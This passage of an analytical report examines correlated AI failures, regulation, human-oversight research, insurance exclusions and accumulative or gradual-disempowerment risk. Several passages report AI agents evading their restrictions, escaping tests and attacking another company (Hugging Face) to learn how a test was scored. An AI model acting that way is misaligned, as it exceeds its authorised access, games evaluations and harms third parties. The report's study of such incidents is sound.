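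The Digital Services Act never defines systemic risk, so companies can argue for a definition that suits them. Hacker and colleagues also worry that companies can use the Act's requirement that assessments be proportionate to justify superficial ones.

The European Commission seems to read systemic risk under the AI Act broadly. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions harmful discrimination at scale as one form this risk can take, and adds that less advanced models may also pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their "scaffolding", the tools built around them. This reading fits the power to designate a model for its impact. But a developer that challenged such a designation in court could point to the Act's definition, which still refers to the most advanced capabilities.

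### Would any of these rules reach a small hiring model?

Suppose that hundreds of employers use the same small model, which does nothing but score job applicants, and that it keeps turning down the same people, as some of the models in the pymetrics study did. The laws would treat it as follows:

| Rules | Would they apply? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | No, because they cover only general-purpose models |
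| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but only from December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | Only if a very large platform built the model into its service |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, because the model needs far too little computing and the harm is of the wrong kind |
| New York City's hiring law | Yes, for jobs in the city |

If the vendor had built its tool on a large language model, that model's developer would have systemic-risk duties. But those duties concern the language model's own risks and would not require anyone to study what happens to job applicants.

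The high-risk rules matter most here. They will require the vendor to manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The vendor does this once for all its customers, so a good check could protect every applicant. Criticism of the Act's systemic-risk chapter can obscure this benefit. But the high-risk rules, like New York City's audits, don't cover whether employers who share a model all reject the same people.

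Some deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. The Commission is seeking comments on a template for these assessments. The duty mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. Most private employers are exempt. The EU's public database will list high-risk hiring systems and the public authorities that use them, but not the private employers that do, so the public won't be able to learn from it how many private employers depend on the same model.

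Hacker and colleagues are therefore right that the rules labelled "systemic" would not cover a clear example of correlated failure. Other parts of the AI Act would cover some of it, but the EU has postponed them.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American law to go much further for the largest developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed:

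- compulsory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators who work inside AI companies, as METR's staff already do at Anthropic
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

He opposes a general pause. His plan differs from SB 53 mainly in that it would let a government say no. It would also apply during training, where the AI Act's research exemption causes problems.

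David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gets regulation that serves its own interests, for example when established companies help write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and there is some reason to be suspicious when an industry agrees on its own regulation. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. Anthropic has already let evaluators in, so a requirement to do so would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

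However, a law with a revenue test like California's could exempt small companies from these costs. The effect of the waiting period would depend on whether it applied to every company that reached a new level or only to the first. Suppose that one company is 45 days ahead of its closest rival and the waiting period is 75 days. If both have to wait, the leader keeps its 45-day lead. If only the leader has to wait, the rival can start using its own model 30 days before the leader can.

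Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine such details, but it doesn't show that the proposals would fail to make AI safer. They might well have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, because evaluators inside OpenAI could have noticed the message board in May. The proposals would not have helped people wronged by welfare or hiring systems.

### The Paris Call

International agreement is much weaker than any of these laws. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The text is not binding and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not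 sign.

The shared alerts may be the most useful part, because a trick that lets one company's agents escape a test could work for another's, and the confidential reports in California and New York won't necessarily reach other developers in time. But a company can only send an alert if its staff recognise that an incident is serious, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

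## Why the checks failed, and who answered for the harm

The cases differ greatly in how many people they reached and how long the trouble lasted:

| Case | Who was exposed | What they shared | How fast it spread | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 benefit recipients | One calculation | Up to 20,000 notices a week | More than four years |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents | A risk model and a harsh repayment rule | New selections every month | More than six years |
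| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Nearly 1,600 applicants | One model | One application at a time | A few months |
| Pymetrics hiring models | About 3.4 million applicants | One vendor and one stored set of game results | One application at a time | Not known |
| Flash crash of 2010 | Investors in US shares | Safety pauses that reacted to the same prices | Minutes | About half an hour |
| Knight Capital | One broker and those it traded with | Old code on eight servers | 1,500 trades a second | 45 minutes |
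| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million computers | One update | Minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, ten days for nearly all repairs |
| PHP flaws | An estimated 70% of websites | One programming language | No known mass break-ins | 71 days from the first report of a working attack |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | About 500 million weekly users | One model | A day or two | About five days |
| Hugging Face break-in | One company and the developers who rely on it | One research model and a message board | Hours, from agent to agent | Less than a week |

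The slow cases took so long partly because the organisations in charge had little reason to hurry. Robodebt's errors appeared in the budget as savings, and the Dutch tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its own fraud checks. An employer loses little by turning down one good applicant among thousands. Knight, by contrast, lost about $10 million for every minute its router ran.

How visible the failure was also mattered. A crashed computer is obvious, but someone who receives a false debt notice or a rejection usually can't tell whether thousands of others got one for the same reason.

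Every case had some kind of check:

| Case | Check in place | Who noticed first | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | In-house lawyers, a tribunal, the Ombudsman | In-house lawyers, before the scheme existed | Taxpayers |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Staff review of each selected file | The National Ombudsman and a tip to the regulator, both in 2017 | Taxpayers |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Bias tests and a live pilot | The city's own team | The city |
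| Pymetrics hiring models | The vendor's correction for bias | Outside researchers, years later | Nobody has compensated applicants |
| Flash crash of 2010 | Pauses at each firm and at the exchange | The exchange's automatic control | Investors whose bad trades stood |
| Knight Capital | A trading limit that wasn't connected to the router | An internal system that sent 97 emails | Mostly Knight |
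| CrowdStrike | An automatic check of each update | Probably customers, when their computers crashed | Mostly customers and their insurers |
| PHP flaws | A small security team | A PHP developer, in 2024 | Volunteers and website owners |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | Tests, expert testers and a user trial | Some of the expert testers, before release | Undecided, with lawsuits pending |
| Hugging Face break-in | Monitoring alerts | A team at OpenAI, about six weeks earlier | Undecided, with a lawsuit pending |

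In five of the ten cases (Robodebt, Knight, PHP, ChatGPT and Hugging Face), somebody saw a warning sign before the harm or the first known attack. The difficulty was getting the warning to someone able and willing to stop the system. In-house legal advice is easy to set aside, and emails that nobody has to read are unreliable warnings.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Many laws rely on human oversight, which sounds like the obvious safeguard. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and found three approaches:

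- Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer. An agency can comply by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests.
- Some stress that staff are free to depart from the algorithm's advice. But people are bad at judging when to do so, and overrule good advice as well as bad.
- Some require "meaningful" oversight, for example by giving staff explanations or training. There is little evidence that these measures make people better at spotting errors.

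The Dutch tax authority would have satisfied the first two approaches, because a staff member always made the final decision. It would probably have failed the third, because reviewers could not see why the model had rated a file risky.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most of these policies. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. How often people miss errors also depends a good deal on the kind of error.

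Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 Americans to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables and could look up the right answer on the same screen. The results count only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

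| Type of error | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled number, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts as emissions | 31% |

The 31% appears to come from a single table, so it is only a rough guide. But participants did even worse on another difficult table, where only 21% accepted the AI's correct figure, so they evidently didn't trust the AI blindly. They could compare numbers but had trouble applying the rules, so they accepted some wrong figures and rejected some correct ones.

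Robodebt's error was hard to detect. The annual income in the tax records was often correct, so a reviewer who only compared figures would have found nothing wrong. To see the problem, the reviewer had to know that the law requires income to be assessed separately for each fortnight.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. When participants had to correct any figure they rejected, they caught fewer errors, presumably because accepting a figure was less work. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. An agency that makes staff justify every override in writing should expect fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken.

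Bias is harder to catch because it may not be visible in any single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI advice that was biased to varying degrees. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men applying for 16 jobs, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With no AI advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time.

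That figure comes from HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, which also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without human review. This review may give applicants little protection. The candidates were equally good, so each choice was defensible on its own.

Experience doesn't seem to solve this. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the professionals' own prejudices, and that they often put their company's interests before fairness.

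Experts are better at catching errors in their own field. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer, which is also a limitation of the emissions experiment.

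In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether a sample was above a 25% threshold only 67 times. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assessments. The experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice, because some of the advice was right.

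These results give little reason to expect a reviewer to protect each person, but a fault shared by many cases is much easier to find. If a system makes the same mistake in 10,000 files, and each file's reviewer has a 1% chance of catching it, about 100 reviewers notice the problem even though about 9,900 people get a wrong decision. By recording every correction and looking for repeats, the agency can find the fault and reopen all 10,000 files. This wouldn't work for the kind of bias in the hiring experiment, which can be found only by comparing outcomes across groups, or if all the reviewers misunderstood the same rule.

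Australia's tribunal members were in effect such reviewers, but the government chose not to act on the pattern in their rulings.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show why the algorithm is appropriate, present evidence that any human oversight works, and get the public's approval for the plan. Amsterdam did much of this, and its experience suggests that the evidence has to include a trial on live cases.

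### Three theories about missing responsibility

Green also warns that human oversight helps agencies and vendors avoid blame, because they can point to the person who approved the decision. Philosophers and social scientists have described several ways responsibility can get lost like this.

The oldest problem is that of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done too little, or known too little, to deserve the blame. *The Problem of Many Hands* traces the phrase to Dennis Thompson's 1980 article on public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in the 1990s, when teams and companies were already building software from parts others had written.

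Robodebt fits the description well. The lawyers who doubted that averaging was legal did not control the policy, and ministers and the Ombudsman relied on what officials told them. Even the two people found to have engaged in serious corrupt conduct did not run the scheme alone.

The law can hold an organisation liable without finding one guilty person. The victims of Robodebt sued the Commonwealth and got their money back without having to work out which official had done what. This worked less well as a deterrent, because taxpayers provided the money. Dividing responsibility among many people therefore obstructs punishment more than it obstructs compensation.

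Machines that learn may create a different problem. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such machines do. The argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for something only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control as long as the machine works as its manual describes. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.
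3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible, and society must either give up such machines or accept a gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer designed the learning method correctly, and the owner used the lift as instructed.

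The Hugging Face break-in looks like a much more serious version of this. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack another company, and OpenAI probably did not foresee that they would do so to learn how a test was scored. But the third step requires more foresight than responsibility normally does. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't have to know whom it will bite to be responsible for the bite. OpenAI knew in May that agents had got around their restrictions, and it was running hacking tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning. It controlled those conditions, even if it couldn't predict what each agent would do.

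Matthias partly anticipates this in a footnote, which accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* points out that when lifts first lost their human operators, liability moved to the manufacturer, the building's owner or a careless passenger. That history is reassuring about automation, but those lifts followed fixed instructions, so it doesn't fully answer an argument about machines that learn. A real gap could remain if a developer tested a model carefully and had no warning signs, and the model still did something of a kind nobody had seen before, but none of the ten cases fits that description.

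Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the people behind it.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and the operators made things worse by shutting off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the indicator the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

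Among the AI cases, hiring software comes closest. Workday says recruiters decide whom to reject. If recruiters follow AI advice as closely as the participants in the hiring experiment did, they have less control than their job suggests. (The experiment did not test Workday's product.)

But discrimination law normally makes the employer liable, not the recruiter. Regulators and courts in the other cases also did not hold the lowest-ranking person responsible. Knight paid the penalty when its technician missed a server, and the Dutch regulator fined the minister of finance, not the officials who reviewed files. Elish studied how the press and the public assign blame, and that blame can ruin a person's reputation whatever a court decides.

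Legal responsibility often fell on a party with little control, usually an organisation. An employer is responsible for software it may not understand, and CrowdStrike's customers bore the cost of a mistake they couldn't have prevented. Liability law works best when the organisation that could have avoided the harm has to pay for it. It works badly when a contract limits what the supplier owes, when volunteers give the software away, or when a victim can't prove what caused the harm.

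### Why insurers fear one large loss

Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can spread the cost through taxes or insurance. Insurance works because many clients pay a small premium and few of them claim in the same year.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses a policy that pays $1 million if an AI system fails, and each business has a 1% chance of claiming in a given year. Claims average $100 million a year. At $12,000 per policy, the insurer collects $120 million. If the failures are independent, the chance that claims exceed $130 million is less than 1 in 500, so the premiums plus a $10 million reserve cover the claims in almost any year.

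Now suppose that half of these businesses rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing them all at once. The insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year. In most years it pays about $50 million and appears to be doing very well, but about once a century it owes an extra $5 billion, which is more than 40 years of premiums.

An insurer that sells more policies to users of the same AI model faces a larger loss if that model fails. Insurers normally pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which spread them across many insurers and countries. That helps less if businesses everywhere use the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS,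 quotes him and compares the problem to terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents.

Insurers also know little about which models their clients use. They have no equivalent of the registers of technology contracts that European bank supervisors use, so they have to ask each client. They have a strong reason to ask because, unlike most businesses, they lose money when their clients' losses are correlated. If insurers charged more for relying on the most popular model, deployers would have a financial reason to choose another. So far, however, many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from coverage instead.

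### What insurers now refuse to cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered it by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Similarly, ordinary policies once covered hacking unintentionally.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks (summarised in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an unproven allegation. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

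In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
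| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. But Jergler reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were adopting the exclusions until clients renewed their policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

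Most of these exclusions are poorly targeted at correlated losses. They remove cover both for a single chatbot's mistake, which insurers could pool like any other accident, and for the failure of a model that thousands of clients share. The standard forms also apply only to generative AI, which they define as systems that learn from data and can create content or responses. Lyons's example of a systemic error is a camera system that passes thousands of defective products. It isn't clear that such a system creates "content or responses", so the exclusion might not apply to it, and it certainly wouldn't apply to Robodebt's arithmetic.

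Chubb is more precise, covering some AI risks but excluding "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients, according to Marketing AI Institute. Businesses are therefore protected against ordinary mistakes but not rare disasters.

CSIS presents a bleaker picture. It cites a chart that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are covered, 9 have limited cover and 90 are excluded. These figures make the gap in cover look larger than it is, because a business doesn't need every policy to cover every risk. If each risk were fully covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 combinations would still count as excluded. Discrimination by hiring software, for instance, remains covered under employment practices insurance.

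The exclusions matter more because AI developers limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and its competitors offer similar terms, although they protect customers against copyright claims. If a company pays $60,000 a year for a model and a flaw in it costs the company $2 million, the company can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. If its insurer has excluded AI, it must cover the other $1.94 million itself.

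Raising the caps would not be enough for a very large failure, because the developers also lack enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, which would give 10,000 harmed customers $30,000 each.

Governments have stepped in when private insurers would not cover similar risks. The United States did so for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain helped create a pool for terrorism risk in 1993. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar program for AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Both ideas would help victims get compensated. But a government guarantee would weaken the incentive to avoid shared dependence, unless developers and deployers paid for it according to the risk they add.

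John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, says a broad AI exclusion in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money from selling cover, but the point is sound, because a business that doesn't know whether it is insured can't sensibly decide how much to rely on one supplier.

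### Do existing frameworks cope poorly?

There is good evidence that these frameworks sometimes cope well. Courts ended Robodebt, and the government then repaid nearly everything it had taken. Amsterdam found that its own model was biased and abandoned it within months. A five-second trading pause at the exchange helped stop the flash crash. PHP's developers fixed two dangerous flaws before any known mass break-in.

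Some of these successes are stronger evidence than others. The PHP fix arrived in time partly because the flaws were hard to exploit. The Robodebt ruling shows that one judgment can protect hundreds of thousands of people, but it came only after the government had avoided one for four years. Amsterdam's pilot is stronger evidence, although the childcare benefits scandal had made the city unusually cautious.

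The exchange's pause is the best example of a check designed for a whole system. It didn't depend on anyone understanding the cause, but a check like this needs a single public number that quickly shows when something is wrong, such as a share price. No such number exists for applicants whom every employer rejects, or for people whose delusions a chatbot encourages, so somebody would have to collect the data first.

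Only some of the checks failed because they examined one system, deployer or victim at a time. Dutch reviewers saw one file at a time, no agency follows applicants from one employer to the next, and in 2010 each trading firm's pause was sensible by itself. But the Australian government could read all the tribunal's rulings, CrowdStrike and OpenAI each controlled the entire system that failed, and PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws for two years. These organisations needed a wider view less than they needed a better test, a clear rule for when to stop, or an outsider with the power to stop them.

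The cases are also a biased sample, because most became known through failure. The public rarely hears when a bank's risk limit blocks a faulty order or a developer catches a bad update before release, so existing checks may work more often than the table suggests. But outsiders know about pymetrics only because the company agreed to share its data, and other vendors may have similar problems that nobody has measured.

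### Is AI incidental?

A sceptic could say that these are ordinary institutional failures. Robodebt relied on simple division, CrowdStrike's engineers miscounted the inputs to a piece of code, and neither of the two market failures involved anything like today's AI. Officials have long hidden unfavourable legal advice, and companies have long ignored warnings.

This is largely right about why the harm went on for so long. It also means many of the most useful remedies have little to do with AI. Publishing tribunal decisions would have helped against Robodebt, connecting a limit to the router would have saved Knight most of its loss, and CrowdStrike could have released its update in stages. A government would be mistaken to wait for a special theory of AI risk before adopting such remedies.

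The objection is weaker for systems that learn, because nobody writes their faults into them. CrowdStrike could trace its outage to a missing 21st input, and Australian officials could have fixed Robodebt by restoring the check with employers. By contrast, Amsterdam's team could see how much each feature contributed to a score but still couldn't explain why the bias had reversed. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users, but it had only an early theory of how several apparently good changes had combined to cause the problem.

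Machine learning also makes it harder to prepare a backup. A second security product written by other engineers would probably not have contained CrowdStrike's miscount. But language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, so a backup model may have the same fault as the one it replaces.

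## Whether failures like these could add up to a catastrophe

None of the ten cases came close to a civilisation-wide failure. Nearly all the computers in the CrowdStrike outage were working again within ten days, and Australia's courts eventually ended Robodebt. But some researchers think failures of this size could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers.

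### How small failures might accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and has a single source, usually a superintelligent AI that seizes the world's resources to pursue its own goal. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems that each do limited damage. The combined damage weakens institutions until a shock causes them to collapse permanently.

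Applied to technology that many organisations share, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI is taking over functions that societies depend on.
2. Its failures are correlated, so they hit many organisations at once.
3. Failures in one sector can spread to others.
4. Each failure leaves society less able to recover from the next.
5. Damage can therefore build up until a shock makes it irreversible.

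Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the United States and China lead separate economic blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

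This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't matter much whether the 40% is right. The trigger is a bigger problem, because Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too.

She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the harm lasts.

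Whether damage accumulates depends mostly on the fourth premise, which a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that each year AI failures do 3 points of new damage to a society, and the society repairs half of the existing damage. Damage then settles at 6 points, and eventually returns to that level even after a large shock.

Now suppose that damage also gets in the way of repair, so that the share repaired each year is 50% minus 2 percentage points for every point of damage. If D is the damage, it stops changing when

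D × (0.5 − 0.02D) = 3

This equation has two solutions, 10 and 15. Damage normally settles at 10 points. A shock of 4 points raises it to 14, and it falls back toward 10 over the following years. A shock of 6 points raises it to 16, and the society then suffers more damage each year than it can repair. If the yearly damage rose from 3 points to 3.2, there would be no stable level. A society could therefore recover from many shocks and still be close to one that it couldn't survive.

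### Losing influence without an accident

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without any system malfunctioning. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse a bad order.

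If AI can do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, the second reason disappears:

1. Firms replace workers with AI, because those that don't will lose to competitors that do.
2. People earn a smaller share of income, so they have less influence as consumers and pay less of the tax.
3. Governments live increasingly off taxes on AI profits. Like some oil-rich states, they have less reason to listen to their citizens, and automated police and armies make protest less effective.
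4. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the change.

Obvious remedies can backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but have little say. In the severe version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

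Unlike an accident, gradual disempowerment can happen while every AI system does exactly what its owner asked, so there is no incident to report or fault to repair. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts it in the same category as Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, "gradual loss of control", but the two need different remedies. Spare capacity and backups help a society recover from accidents, but they don't restore influence that people have lost.

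The weakest step in the argument is from people being unnecessary to governments ignoring them. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But pensioners live among workers the state depends on, and no country has yet operated with almost no need for human labour.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, though people who dislike what AI is doing to them can organise against it. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, and to Kulveit and colleagues, who explain why they expect resistance to fail. But it fits the Australian case, where recipients went to court and won.

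But Jedlička doesn't find resistance entirely reassuring. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, even with good management, in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows so quickly from the last that there is little time or slack to intervene. Sooner or later, several small faults will combine in a way nobody expected. Extra safety devices can make this worse by adding more parts that interact.

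Perrow also thought such systems were almost impossible to organise well. Staff need freedom to improvise when solving complex problems, but they also need strict central rules because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion.

The flash crash of 2010 fits this theory best, because each firm's safety pause was sensible on its own but not in combination with the others. CrowdStrike's system was tightly coupled, but its outage came from a miscount that better testing would have caught. Robodebt was neither complex nor tightly coupled, since the calculation was simple and the government had years to stop it.

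Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow by studying organisations that should have had such accidents but rarely did, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. These high-reliability organisations train constantly and treat near misses as warnings. They follow strict routines in normal times but let the people who know most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank, which partly solves Perrow's problem.

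Perrow's theory supports the third premise, that failures can spread in ways nobody foresaw. The Berkeley research is evidence against the fourth, because it shows that an organisation can learn from mistakes and stay able to recover. But that finding may not apply to a whole economy. An aircraft carrier, for example, has one commander, and its crew usually sees a mistake immediately. Nobody commands all the companies that use the same AI model, and a hiring vendor may never find out which applicants it wrongly rejected.

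### The case for AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against expecting a catastrophe is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The two Princeton computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in control.

Their first argument is that a new capability has little effect until companies turn it into products and organisations change how they work, which takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

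Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Their second argument is that slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the flash crash. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and did well, but Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

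Finally, they argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, since nobody can predict every failure. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this would create single points of failure. This position directly addresses correlated failure, but competition helps less than it might because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

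Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about gradual harms such as inequality and the loss of public trust, and expect them to matter more than a sudden AI takeover. But they disagree with Kasirzadeh about how bad these harms could get, calling them "unlikely to be existential". They exclude military AI from their analysis and concede that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data.

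Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety concerns slow adoption is strongest when whoever adopts a system also suffers from its mistakes. With Robodebt, the victims suffered from the government's mistakes, and the government expanded the scheme very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar problem with social media, where companies have faced less pressure to be safe because it is hard to prove what harm their products do.

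Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified or qualified several points. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, not just potential catastrophes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they stressed that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They did not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and thought that poorly defended hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. This concession matters because Kasirzadeh's catastrophe starts with an attack on power grids.

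The most significant qualification came that July, when Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but doubts that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Is adoption still slow?

Economy-wide figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In their May essay, they cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. These totals can hide losses among particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job. At the 2025 rate of growth, it would take until about 2030 for half of enterprises in the European Union to use AI.

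Capability has advanced much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and by 2026 had agents that could write entire files. Unreleased models have also found weaknesses in internet cryptography, which is a more striking sign of progress.

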